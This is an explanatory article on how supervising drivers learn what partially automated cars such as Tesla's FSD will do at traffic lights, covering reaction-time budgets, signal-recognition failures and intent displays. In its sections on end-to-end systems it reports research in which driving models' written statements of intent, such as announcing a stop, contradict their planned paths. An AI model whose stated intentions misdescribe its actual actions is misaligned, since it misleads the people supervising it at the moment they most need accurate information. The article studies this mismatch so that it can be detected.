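# Telling a supervising driver what an automated car will do at a traffic signal

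## What a supervising driver must do at a traffic signal, and in how much time

Partially automated cars steer, accelerate and brake by themselves, while the person at the wheel, the *supervising driver*, stays responsible for the driving. For most of the trip this driver doesn't use the pedals or steering wheel, but must watch the road and the car and intervene when the car makes a mistake. Some of these cars drive themselves on city streets as well as on motorways, so they also slow down for red lights, wait at the line and drive on at green. One system that does this is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, formerly called FSD (Beta).

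An error at a junction can send the car into crossing traffic within a few seconds. Whether the driver can prevent that depends largely on how early they learn what the car is about to do.

### One approach to a red light

Suppose a car with FSD active approaches a junction at 50 km/h with no vehicle ahead of it. Its cameras detect the traffic light, and its software has to determine the *signal state*, which is what the light is showing for the car's lane: red, yellow, green, an arrow, flashing or off. From the signal state and the rest of the scene, the software selects a *planned response*, such as stopping at the line or driving on. If the planned response is to stop and all goes well, the car begins to brake some tens of metres before the line, stops, and sets off again when the light turns green.

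The driver has to see the light, work out whether it applies to the car's lane, judge whether the car is going to stop, and press the brake if it is not. Once the car has stopped, the driver also has to make sure it stays at the line until the light changes. In its owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla makes the driver responsible for determining whether to stop or continue at an intersection, and tells drivers never to depend on Full Self-Driving (FSD) for that judgement. Tesla also warns that in rare cases FSD may not slow down or stop properly for a traffic light. Pressing the brake pedal, steering by hand or pressing a button on the steering wheel switches FSD off, and the driver then does all of the driving.

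The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that investigates vehicle defects and can seek recalls, takes the same view of who is responsible. *ODI Resume* (2025), the notice that opened NHTSA's investigation of FSD, states that the driver remains fully responsible at all times, including for obeying traffic law.

### Level 2 and Level 3

The engineering association SAE International maintains a six-level scale that engineers use to describe how driver and car divide the work, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Tesla classes FSD as Level 2. A Level 2 system steers and controls the car's speed, while the driver must "constantly supervise" it, according to *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). By that definition, the person at the wheel is driving even with both feet off the pedals.

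At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may look away until the car issues a *takeover request*, an alert to take control. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, says manufacturers could let drivers read, text or watch a video while some Level 3 features are running, as long as they remain available to drive.

Levels 2 and 3 also differ in how much time the driver gets to take over. Under the definitions in ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues a takeover request. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 3 car with a faulty radar sensor alerts the driver and keeps driving, at lower speed, while the driver gets ready. In another, a camera fails in a simpler Level 1 system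 that keeps a car in its lane. The system shows a message and switches itself off at the same moment, and the driver must steer at once. Level 2 drivers are in much the same position. Under SAE's table of roles, which the law firm Simmons Wavelength reproduces in *Level of Driving Automation*, they must take over the entire driving task immediately whenever the situation requires it.

A car's automation level describes the roles its makers designed, not how well anyone performs them. ISO and SAE International note that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. In October 2026, after a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway and hit a parked patrol car, the California Highway Patrol similarly said that driver-assistance technology does not relieve drivers of their responsibility. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on,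 though Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that nobody has independently confirmed this.

Level 3 systems have so far had little use at traffic lights. NHTSA describes the technology as not widely available to buyers. *Level 3 Automation Is Here*, an undated article by the consultancy Kittelson, lists the conditions for using Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz: daylight, clear weather, speeds below 40 mph, and certain divided highways with no intersections or traffic lights. Those conditions may have changed, but for now a driver supervising a car at a signal is usually using a Level 2 system.

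The software can issue a takeover request only if it detects a problem, and it detects none when it has misclassified a red light as green. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, use the term *silent failure* for an error that comes with no alert, so that the driver must notice it unaided. Such an error can happen when a component malfunctions, when the system reaches a limit that its software cannot recognise, or when the software misclassifies something on the road. FSD has a takeover alert, a chime with the message "Take over immediately", but Tesla describes it as a response to situations in which the system cannot steer the car, and the system may be steering normally when the car is about to run a red light.

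ISO and SAE International do not count a brief lapse by a Level 2 system as a "system failure" if the lapse comes from the inherent limits of the design. The term "silent failure" is broader and covers any error without an alert, whether or not a part of the car has malfunctioned.

### Why a traffic light is hard to supervise

A supervising driver needs what psychologists and engineers who study people in charge of machines call *situation awareness*. *Analyzing Factors Influencing Situation Awareness in Autonomous Vehicles* (Ignatious, El-Sayed and colleagues, 2023) summarises the three parts of the standard definition, which comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. *Perception* is noticing the relevant things in the surroundings, *comprehension* is understanding what they mean together, and *projection* is foreseeing what will happen next.

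At a red light the first two are usually easy, because the driver sees a red lamp and knows that it means stop. Projection is the difficult part, because the driver of a partially automated car has to foresee the car's behaviour as well as everyone else's. The software decides whether the car will stop, and the driver, who would make that decision in an ordinary car, has to infer it.

For most of the approach, the driver has very little from which to infer whether the car will stop. A car that will stop for the light and a car that will run it travel at the same speed in the same lane until braking should begin. The driver then has to notice that the car is not slowing down, which requires already having some idea of when it should.

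Drivers can predict only roughly where the car will start braking. Its speed on the approach varies, because FSD adjusts to the driver's chosen speed profile, posted limits and surrounding traffic. Tesla also warns that FSD's behaviour may appear inconsistent to the driver, and tells drivers never to make assumptions about where the system will stop or continue. This is best read as advice not to trust such a prediction. Drivers still need to make one so that they can tell if the car has passed the point where they expected it to brake.

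FSD uses a cabin camera to check that the driver is attentive, and displays warnings to a driver who repeatedly looks away. But a driver can pass this check by looking straight at a red light and still not know what the car will do. Attention is also harder to sustain when there is less to do. *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals*, a 2026 paper on monitoring drivers with wearable sensors, treats this difficulty as particularly significant at Levels 2 and 3.

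A cautious driver can brake at every red light before there is any evidence of an error. This works, but it switches FSD off each time, even when the car would have stopped without help. Alternatively, the car could reveal its planned response earlier. An *intent display* is any picture, text, sound or vibration that conveys the planned response to the driver before the car carries it out. For example, a line of text indicating that the car will stop at the light ahead is an intent display if it appears before the car starts braking.

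### The time available on the approach

Two quantities determine whether a driver can prevent a violation or crash. *Takeover time* runs from a takeover request, or from the start of a silent failure, to the driver's first steering, braking or accelerating input. The *time budget* runs from the first available cue to the last moment at which the driver can still prevent the violation or crash, and the driver's response must fit within it. Mole and colleagues stress that reaction time alone does not determine safety, because the same response can be early enough on one road and too late on another, depending on the car's speed and position.

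Simple mechanics gives the time available to the driver at a red light. Let v be the car's speed, a the rate at which it usually brakes for a light, b the rate of hard braking, and t the driver's takeover time. A car that slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it usually begins to brake when it is that far from the stop line. If it doesn't brake there, a driver with no other information can see for the first time that something is wrong. The calculation therefore counts the silent failure from that point, even if the software misclassified the light earlier.

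Under hard braking the car needs only v²/(2b). That distance from the line marks the last point at which the driver can still stop in time. Between the two points the car covers v²/(2a) − v²/(2b) at a steady speed v. Dividing by v gives the time budget:

time budget = v/(2a) − v/(2b)

The driver spends t seconds of this noticing the problem and moving a foot to the brake. What is left over is the driver's window:

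window = v/(2a) − v/(2b) − t

If the window is positive, it is how long the driver can hesitate or glance away and still stop the car before the line. If it is negative, the car crosses the line even when the driver reacts as quickly as the calculation assumes.

At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 m/s. Suppose hard braking is 7 m/s² and the driver takes 1.5 s to respond. If the car usually brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it should begin about 48 m before the line. The time budget is then about 2.5 s and the window about 1.0 s. If the car usually brakes at 3 m/s², it should begin only 32 m before the line, so the budget falls to 1.3 s and the window is slightly less than zero. Even if the driver then brakes as hard as possible, the car crosses the line at about 21 km/h and stops about 2.5 m beyond it.

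The result depends on speed in a way that may be surprising:

| Speed | Budget, usual braking 2 m/s² | Window | Budget, usual braking 3 m/s² | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.5 s | 0.0 s | 0.8 s | −0.7 s |
| 50 km/h | 2.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.3 s | −0.2 s |
| 70 km/h | 3.5 s | 2.0 s | 1.9 s | 0.4 s |

A slower car gives its driver less time to notice that the car has failed to brake and to respond, because it can start braking much later while the driver's reaction time stays the same. However, a crash at 30 km/h is less severe than one at 70 km/h. Late, firm braking also leaves the driver less time, so a car that brakes early and gently is easier to supervise.

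These inputs are illustrative and don't describe a particular car. The 1.5 s is within the range of roughly 1 to 2 s that Mole and colleagues give for steering responses to obvious silent failures in the laboratory, but braking responses may well be slower. At 50 km/h, one extra second of takeover time would use up the whole window, even if the car usually brakes gently. The calculation also assumes a dry road and hard braking that reaches full strength instantly. If a wet road limited hard braking to 4 m/s², the window would shrink from 1.0 s to about 0.2 s.

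On real approaches, braking is also a less reliable cue. The software may brake for a stationary car ahead, however it has interpreted the light. If the light turns yellow late in the approach, a lack of braking is ambiguous too. For example, if it changes when the car is 40 m from the line at 50 km/h, stopping takes a steady 2.4 m/s², which is more than the gentle car normally uses. Driving on might then be a reasonable choice or the start of an error, and the driver briefly cannot tell which.

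If an intent display shows the planned response T seconds before usual braking begins, the driver gets the first cue T seconds sooner. The last moment for hard braking does not change, so the window grows by up to T seconds. With usual braking at 3 m/s² and 2 s of notice, the window grows from −0.2 s to about 1.8 s.

The gain is "up to" T because the driver may use part of that time to look at the display and understand it. The driver must also be able to see that the light is red to recognize that an announcement that the car will drive on is cause for alarm. If the display announces a stop that the car then fails to make, the driver gains no time and may even respond later than without the display.

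### A stopped car that moves off against red

A car can also stop correctly and then set off while the light is still red. NHTSA believes this happened in at least some of the FSD crashes reported to it. This can surprise the driver in a different way, because the car has just behaved as though its software had recognised the light, and after half a minute's wait the driver may be watching pedestrians or the traffic on the other road. The driver at least has the car's movement as a cue, but the car also moves when the light has turned green, so the driver may have to look up and check before braking.

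Suppose the car accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² and the crossing traffic is 8 m ahead. After t seconds the car has travelled ½ × 2 × t² metres and reached a speed of 2t m/s. Braking at 7 m/s² then stops it in another (2t)²/(2 × 7) metres. If the driver brakes after 1.5 s, the car is travelling at 3 m/s, or 11 km/h, and stops about 2.9 m from where it started. If the driver brakes after 2.5 s, the car is travelling at 5 m/s and stops after about 8.0 m, at the edge of the crossing traffic.

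These inputs are also illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. The total distance grows with the square of the driver's delay, so one more second nearly triples it. In this example, the driver has about 2.5 s to prevent a crash. There may be almost no time to prevent the violation, because a car waiting with its front bumper at the line crosses it almost as soon as the wheels turn.

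Advance notice therefore helps the driver of a stopped car even more. If the car gave one second's notice before moving, a driver who needs 1.5 s to respond would brake half a second after it started moving, and the car would stop after about 0.3 m. With more than 1.5 s of notice, the same driver could have a foot on the brake before the car moved.

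## How a car reads a traffic signal, and how detection, decision and display can fail separately

To stop for a red light, a car's software has to find the lamps in the camera image, classify their state, work out which signal applies to the car's lane, combine the result with map data and earlier images, and plan a response. It also shows the driver something on the screen. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. For example, a car might classify and display a red light correctly and still drive through it.

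Researchers usually measure these failures by testing research models on recorded or simulated driving. The results indicate which steps are difficult, but not how often a production car runs a red light.

### Finding the lamps

An automated car reads traffic lights mainly with cameras. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) usually play only a supporting role because traffic lights are small and their meaning depends on colour, as Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*.

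Detection fails when something hides the lamps or washes them out. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, the manual page for a feature that stops the car at junctions, lists many causes, including direct sunlight, heavy rain, snow, fog, a dirty or badly calibrated camera, and a tree or large vehicle in the way. Hills, sharp curves and a vehicle close in front can also keep a light out of view. The car may then not respond to the junction at all.

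A common measure of detection is *mean average precision*, or mAP. It is averaged over the classes of light, and it falls when a detector misses labelled lamps, reports lamps that aren't there or assigns the wrong class. *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an mAP of 79.6% for a model that runs on a small in-car chip at 25 frames per second. Because mAP combines all three kinds of error, this figure doesn't mean that the model misses one lamp in five.

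The human-made labels behind such scores also contain errors. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, describes a red arrow that annotators left unlabelled. A detector that correctly finds an unlabelled light is scored as having made an error. The survey also found lights whose class changes from one frame to the next because annotators labelled each image separately.

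### Classifying their state

Colour is only part of a traffic signal's state. *CASCADE* (2026), a dataset of annotated driving scenes, records the colour, shape (round or arrow) and mode (fixed, flashing or off) of each cluster of lamps.

Colour is fairly easy to classify once the software has found the lamp. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), another driving dataset, uses a simple rule that counts how many of the bright pixels inside the lamp's outline fall within fixed ranges of hue. The results agreed with human annotators on 97.81% of 11,318 lights. The hue ranges for red and yellow overlap slightly, and the dataset relies on the automatic labels only for red and green.

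Arrows have received less testing. *Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that in the Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset, a widely used collection from California, the training images have 15 classes covering colours and arrows, while the test images have only red, yellow, green and off. A model can therefore score well on this test without being able to distinguish a red arrow from a round red light.

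Flashing lamps cause a different problem, because a single image can show them while they are dark. *aUToLights* (2023) describes a traffic-light tracking system trained on a flashing yellow arrow used in Michigan, which alternates between lit and dark. In a dark frame, the arrow looks the same as a signal that has lost power, so the software has to track the lamp over time to tell the two apart.

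### Deciding which signal applies

A driver approaching a large junction may see half a dozen lights, of which one or two apply to their lane. *Robust Traffic Light Detection Using Salience-Sensitive Loss* (2023) says that a car should disregard, for example, a light at the next junction along the road, or a left-turn signal when the car isn't in the turning lane. Pedestrian signals also cause confusion. *DriveAgent-R1* (2025) documents a failure in which a driving model correctly identified its own light as green, then retrieved a second camera view, mistook a red pedestrian light for its own signal and planned to stop.

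Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, measured how often models make mistakes of this kind. Their benchmark uses front-camera images from a dataset called OpenLane-V2, with 5,147 frames for validation. For each frame, a model has to output a colour and a "go" or "stop" label for each of four manoeuvres: driving straight on, turning left, turning right and making a U-turn. The *false-go rate* is the share of "stop" manoeuvres that the model labels "go". The *false-stop rate* is the share of "go" manoeuvres that it labels "stop". These are some of the results on the benchmark's main subset:

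| Method | False-go | False-stop |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' model, which predicts each manoeuvre directly | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| TLD-READY, which matches arrow symbols to manoeuvres | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| TopoPoint, which reconstructs the lanes and links lights to them | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model fine-tuned for the task | 28.1% | 2.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a general model without training for the task | 1.3% | 48.8% |

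Nemotron has the lowest false-go rate only because it outputs "stop" for almost half of the manoeuvres that the signals permit. The high false-go rates may be partly due to the benchmark's rule that a manoeuvre with no signal of its own counts as "go". Under that rule, a model that overlooks a red light, or fails to link it to a manoeuvre, can easily output "go".

The best model gave the right colour for 90.2% of manoeuvres, well below the 97.81% for lamps whose position was already known. The two figures come from different datasets and methods, but they suggest that finding the right lamp is harder than identifying its colour.

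A false-go rate of 13.7% applies to single images, and a car records many images on each approach, so the rate isn't the share of red lights a car would run. If errors in successive frames were independent, a majority vote over three frames would reduce the rate to about 5%, and longer sequences would reduce it much further. But many causes of error persist from one frame to the next. If the software has linked the car's lane to the wrong signal, it may repeat the mistake in every frame until the car reaches the stop line.

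### Using maps and earlier frames

The software can use a map to look up where to expect a traffic light and which lanes the light controls, but the map can be out of date. Tesla warns that even its latest map data does not include every light, and that its junction feature relies heavily on the cameras.

The map and camera can also conflict. If the map shows a light that the camera doesn't detect, a truck may be blocking the camera's view, and a car that ignores the map could run a red light. But the city may also have removed the light, in which case a car that follows the map would stop unnecessarily. NHTSA has asked Tesla how its software resolves such conflicts.

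Earlier frames help the software handle flashing lamps and brief obstructions if its memory is long enough. The in-car chip model combines three consecutive frames, which span only 0.08 s at 25 frames per second. If a flashing lamp stays dark for half a second, all three frames can show it as off. A longer memory would solve this, but software that averages over a longer period may be slower to register that a green light has turned yellow.

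Even a car with cameras, lidar and detailed maps can record incomplete signal information. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examined over 360,000 scenes with traffic signals, recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars, and found that 71.7% of the signal states were missing or unknown. The figure is high partly because it includes the lights for every approach, while the cameras mainly capture those facing the car.

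Some of the recorded states were also wrong. In one scene, the data showed a red left-turn signal while several waiting cars set off and crossed the line. The original data implied a red-light running rate of 15.7%. Yan and colleagues inferred the likely signal states from traffic movement and the rule that conflicting streams don't get green together, and the rate fell to 2.9%. The lower rate doesn't independently confirm the corrections, because the method looks for states under which most vehicles obey the lights. A car couldn't use the full method on the road, because the method uses traffic movement from after each moment as well as before.

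### Planning a response

Even when the software has identified the signal correctly, it still has to choose what to do. It has little choice at a steady red light, but at a yellow one it must judge distance and speed. For yellow lights, *CASCADE*'s annotations also record whether the car was already in the junction and whether it could have cleared the junction safely.

A planner can run a red light even when it doesn't have to detect the light itself. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a learned driving policy that receives the light's state as an input instead of recognising it in an image. On recorded scenes in which the human driver had obeyed the signal, the policy had a red-light violation rate of 3.88%. Adding a reward for obeying lights during training cut this to 2.03%. The version without this reward still had higher overall scores on the nuPlan benchmark, because nuPlan doesn't penalise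 running a red light.

Some of the 3.88% may come from bad data. nuPlan infers traffic light states from how vehicles move, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, and these inferences can be wrong.

Research on collisions also suggests that planning can fail even when detection works. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analyses simulated crashes between a driving model called DiffusionDrive and other road users. The model had detected the other road user in 95.9% of the crashes. The scenes were deliberately difficult and had no traffic signals, so the percentage can't be applied to red lights.

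### How end-to-end systems separate the screen from the plan

In a system built from separate steps, the software stores the signal state as an explicit value. The planner and the screen can both use that value, so a driver who sees a red light on the screen has some reason to think the planner is also using a red signal state.

An *end-to-end* system instead learns to turn camera images directly into a path for the car to follow. It does not need to contain an explicit value for the signal state. To draw a traffic light on the screen, engineers have to add another output or run a separate recognition system, and the path might not depend on either.

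*RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) added outputs for the traffic light and the stop line to an end-to-end model. The model's output for the light's colour matched that of a conventional recognition system 93.7% of the time. In frames where the recorded car had stayed behind the line at a red light, the model's planned path crossed the line 6.8% of the time, compared with 7.3% without the added outputs. Unnecessary stops at green rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

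The reduction in red-light crossings is small, and the paper gives no margins of error. Sudhakar and colleagues caution that the model's colour output doesn't show that the planner uses the colour. They compared planned paths with recorded drives and did not let the model control a car, where it might have corrected a bad plan a moment later.

Some end-to-end models also produce text, such as a statement that the car will slow down. A display that showed this text to the driver could misstate the car's plan. In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) tested a model called MindDrive in simulation and found that its stated decision contradicted its planned path on the vast majority of frames. They attribute this to training data whose text nobody had checked against the expert driver's path, and to later training that mainly rewarded good paths.

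Their own model, Commit2Drive, learns from text labels derived from the expert's next three seconds of driving. It is also trained to carry out other permissible decisions in the same scene, so that it can't ignore the stated decision. This training reduced contradictions to 1.8% of frames. Nothing enforces agreement between the stated decision and the driving while the car is moving, so it isn't guaranteed.

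### Four things that can disagree

What the driver sees therefore depends on four separate things:

- The *state perceived* is the software's classification of the light.
- The *state shown* is the light on the screen, if there is one.
- The *response planned* is what the car is about to do.
- The *response shown* is what an intent display indicates that the car is about to do.

NHTSA asks Tesla to report each of these separately for every crash in its FSD investigation (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

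A screen may show only some of this information. Tesla's junction feature shows the signal's state by drawing the traffic light, and the car's response by drawing a red line where the car will stop. It draws a light in bold if the car will respond to it and faded if the car will not, for instance because the light belongs to an adjacent lane.

The table below lists the main ways a car can fail, or appear to fail, at a red light, assuming the screen shows both a light and a planned response.

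| Failure | State perceived | State shown | Response planned | Response shown | What a driver who compares screen and road could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light misread | Green | Green | Drive on | Drive on | The icon and the planned response both contradict the red light |
| Light missed or assigned to another lane | None | None, or faded | Drive on | Drive on | A light is missing or faded on the screen, and the planned response contradicts the red light |
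| Wrong icon | Red | Green | Stop | Stop | The icon contradicts the red light, but the planned response is correct |
| Wrong plan | Red | Red | Drive on | Drive on | The planned response contradicts both the red light and the icon |
| Wrong plan and wrong intent display | Red | Red | Drive on | Stop | Nothing, until the car fails to brake |

If the screen shows only the traffic light, the driver can't see when the car's plan is wrong. The driver sees a red light on the road and on the screen, and may take this as evidence that the car will stop.

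A wrong icon is less dangerous in itself, since the car will stop. But if the screen shows no planned response, the driver can't easily tell a wrong icon from a misread light, and braking is the sensible reaction to both. When only the icon is wrong, the driver intervenes unnecessarily and may give the icon less attention next time.

The same comparison also helps when the software misreads a green light as red. A message that the car will stop gives the driver a chance to press the accelerator before the car brakes in front of following traffic.

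### Why a car can show its plan but not its error

An intent display could help with failures that no warning can cover. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Software can warn of an error only if it has some information that indicates the error.
2. When the software misclassifies a red light as green and nothing else contradicts this, it has no such information.
3. The software still has a planned response, which is to drive on.
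4. It can display this response without determining whether it is correct.
5. The driver can see the actual light.

A driver who sees a red light and learns that the car is set to drive on can therefore recognise an error that the software could not have warned about.

The car can warn the driver about some of its errors in reading a signal, but not all. Classifiers usually produce a score for each possible colour, and a low score for the winning colour can trigger a warning. A warning can also be triggered when a map shows a light that the camera hasn't found, or when the state a signal broadcasts by radio differs from what the camera detected. If a warning based on low scores triggers easily, it will also go off at many lights that the software has read correctly. If it doesn't, it will miss errors in which the wrong colour has a high score. The argument for displaying the car's intent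 to the driver applies most clearly to those high-scoring errors.

The third premise holds only if the plan exists early enough. Sudhakar and colleagues' model plans 5 s ahead. At a steady 50 km/h, a car covers about 69 m in that time, so a plan to drive through the light would first reach the stop line when the car is about 69 m away. The gently braking car in the earlier example begins to slow about 48 m from the line, so the display could reveal the error up to 1.5 s before the driver could notice the lack of braking. That is a best case, because the software keeps updating its plan.

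The fourth premise holds only if the display gets its information from the plan itself. Unlike MindDrive's text, a drawing of the planned path would meet this condition, because the car follows that path.

Tesla warns drivers not to assume that the car can detect a traffic light just because they can see it. A camera can miss a light that the driver sees clearly, so the driver can sometimes catch the car's mistake. Thick fog or low sun may hide the light from both.

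#### A car that detects red and still goes

An intent display is useful when the software misreads a light, and also when it reads the light correctly but plans the wrong response. In the second case, the software has the information needed to detect the error. A simple check could compare the perceived light with the planned response and, in addition to the display, sound an alert if the light is red and the planned path crosses the line. Zhang and colleagues cite research on monitors that look for similar mismatches between a model's reasoning and its actions.

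*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied this type of failure with stationary obstacles instead of traffic lights. It tested Alpamayo-1.5, an end-to-end model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. In simulated scenes with an obstacle in the car's lane, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. Yet a simple classifier, given only the model's internal representation of the images, could distinguish scenes with an obstacle from otherwise identical scenes without one, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

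The planned path depended mostly on the car's recent speed. Removing the record of that speed changed the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. The failure also persisted when the model could keep updating its plan as it drove. In 24 simulated scenes where the car had to brake to avoid a stopped vehicle, it slowed somewhat but still hit the vehicle in 13.

In one experiment, they turned a stopped vehicle, 8 m ahead, sideways across the lane. The share of written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the length of the planned path changed by only 0.41 m. If the car had displayed its written reasoning, the driver would have read that it was going to stop and would have had no reason to brake until it was too late, which is the last failure in the table. A display of the planned path would have shown the car driving into the vehicle.

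Turning the vehicle also changed the camera images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning, as Cercola and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't establish how often a model would treat a red light this way either. But it shows that a model's stated intention can differ from its planned movement, so an intent display should use the planned movement.

#### A wrong green icon and a driver who isn't looking up

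A driver who is looking at the screen instead of the road poses a bigger problem for the argument. If the software misreads a red light as green, the screen shows a green light and indicates that the car will drive on. Because these agree, nothing on the screen looks wrong. The driver can discover the error only by looking at the real light, so the fifth premise is false for this driver.

The icon may even make things worse, because it lets the driver read the screen instead of looking up at the light. The icon is wrong in the situation where the driver most needs to check the light.

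A message that the car will drive on is a little safer, because it doesn't include what the light is showing, so the driver still has a reason to look. But most such messages will appear at green lights. After hundreds of them, a driver may take "driving on" to mean "the light is green", and the message would then be as misleading as the icon.

A driver can compare a message with the light most easily when both are in the same line of sight, for example if the car projects the message onto the windscreen. If the message is on a central touchscreen, the driver has to look away from the road and back, which uses up part of the time that the early notice provides. A short sound or vibration before the car drives on would avoid this, but it would have to occur at real green lights too, since the software cannot distinguish them from a light it has misread as green.

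## Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, which announces its stops and asks for confirmation

A driver may stop checking the signal after the car has correctly displayed "driving on" at hundreds of green lights. Tesla's older Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control avoids this because the car stops by default at almost every light it detects, whatever the colour. It announces the stop on its screen and drives on only if the driver presses the accelerator. Tesla released the feature in 2020 and still labels it a beta.

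### What happens on an approach

The feature runs on top of either of two driver aids. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver steers. Autosteer does the same and also keeps the car in its lane. In its owner's manual, Tesla describes what happens when a car with one of these active approaches a green light and has no vehicle in front of it:

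1. A message on the screen informs the driver that the car has detected a traffic light and intends to slow down.
2. The car slows, and a red line appears on the screen's drawing of the road to mark where it will stop.
3. If the driver briefly presses the accelerator, the line turns grey, and the car returns to its set speed and drives through.
4. If the driver does nothing, the car stops at the line, even though the light is green.

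The car responds the same way to a flashing yellow light and a light that is off. At a red light, it stops, then waits for the driver to press the accelerator even after the light turns green.

The message and the red line are both intent displays. According to Tesla's UK support page, the message gives the reason for the stop and the estimated distance to it. If the message doesn't include a colour, the car has not confirmed what the light is showing, so the driver can tell whether the software has classified the light or only detected it. Neither the manual nor the support page gives the distance at which the message first appears, so they don't establish how much notice the driver gets.

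The car doesn't ask for confirmation when it follows another vehicle through a green light. The stop line on the screen turns green, and the car drives on if it isn't in a turning lane and detects the driver's hands on the steering wheel.

The feature can't make turns. In a turning lane, the car stops at the line, and if the driver then presses the accelerator without steering, it goes straight ahead.

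### How the confirmation rule has changed since 2020

The feature already required the driver's permission at green lights in a leaked manual that Electrek (2020) published in March 2020. Tesla gave the feature to volunteer testers on 16 April. Nedelea (2020) reported in *Tesla Launches Autopilot Traffic Light And Stop Sign Control* that Tesla began a general US release later that month to owners who had bought the Full Self-Driving package and whose cars had its newer "hardware 3" computer.

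Drivers had to accept a warning, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla issues strong ‘Beta’ warning*, before they could switch the feature on. In it, Tesla told them that the car might "slowdown often at first" and would behave more naturally as the company learned from its customers' cars.

Tesla then relaxed the rule twice. In June 2020 it exempted cars that were following another vehicle. The release notes in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla updates Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control for green lights* introduce the green stop line for this case. In October, Tesla told its testers that the car might also drive through some green lights without confirmation when there was no vehicle ahead, if the path through the junction was straight. Electrek's *Tesla pushes new software update* (2020) compares this with Tesla's automatic lane changes, which needed the driver's confirmation until Tesla had gathered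 enough data to make it optional. After the October change, a car stopped at a red light still needed confirmation before setting off.

The manuals that Tesla published for several countries in 2026, including the UK, omit the October exception. They require confirmation at a green light unless the car is following another vehicle. Tesla may have withdrawn the exception, or it may apply at so few junctions that the manuals leave it out.

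The feature is still available in 2026, but not on every car. In the US, Tesla's *About Self-Driving* lists it for "select" vehicles, alongside FSD, which proceeds at green without confirmation. Tesla's Canadian manual has the same restriction. Tesla includes the feature in its Tesla Assisted Driving Basic package in the UK and Ireland, and in its FSD package in New Zealand. In the United Arab Emirates, Tesla's *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* still listed it as "upcoming" in March 2026.

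More drivers in Europe are gaining access to FSD, which doesn't ask for confirmation and which Tesla now sells there as Tesla Assisted Driving. Italy provisionally approved it on 20 November 2026, becoming the twelfth EU country to do so, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) lands approval in Italy, its 12th EU country* (2026).

Tesla's Dutch manual can leave a driver whose car has both systems unsure which rule applies. It includes FSD among the features with which the car slows down at a green light and waits for confirmation. Further down, it lists only Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer as working this way.

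### Why the car stops unless the driver confirms

An inattentive driver is most likely to do nothing. With this feature, the car then stops, so it doesn't run a red light that it has detected. An ordinary intent display protects only a driver who sees it and responds in time.

The default also protects against misread colours. If the software has detected a light but classified red as green, the car still plans to stop, because it would stop at a green light too. The table applies the manual's rules to a driver who does nothing:

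| Actual light | What the software detects | Line on the screen | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A red light | Red | Stops |
| Red | A green light, with no vehicle ahead | Red | Stops, despite the error |
| Red | A green light, with a vehicle ahead that drives through | Green | Runs the red light |
| Red | No light, or a light for another lane | None | Runs the red light |
| Green | A green light, with no vehicle ahead | Red | Stops unnecessarily |
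| Green | A green light, with a vehicle ahead that drives through | Green | Drives on |

The exception for following another vehicle makes the feature less annoying but removes some of this protection. If the vehicle ahead runs a red light and the software misreads that light as green, the car can follow it through. These errors should rarely coincide, but a driver who is also watching the vehicle ahead may be slow to notice.

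According to the manual, a car waiting at the front of the queue doesn't set off until the driver presses the accelerator, so misreading the light isn't enough to send it into the junction.

### Missed lights

Stopping by default doesn't help if the software never detects the light. Tesla says that if the screen doesn't show a red stop line at a junction, the car will not slow down or stop.

The missing line is still a useful cue. This feature should show a red line on the approach to any light, or a green one when the car is behind another vehicle, so if neither appears, something is wrong, whatever colour the light is. With a system that drives through green lights by itself, the car normally plans no stop at green, so the driver has to check the actual light to know whether something is wrong.

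However, drivers may find it hard to notice when the line fails to appear on the screen. They need to know roughly when to expect it, which depends on how early the camera detects each light. A driver who misses this cue can react only in the time left between the car failing to brake and reaching the stop line. After many correct stops, the driver may also expect the car to stop.

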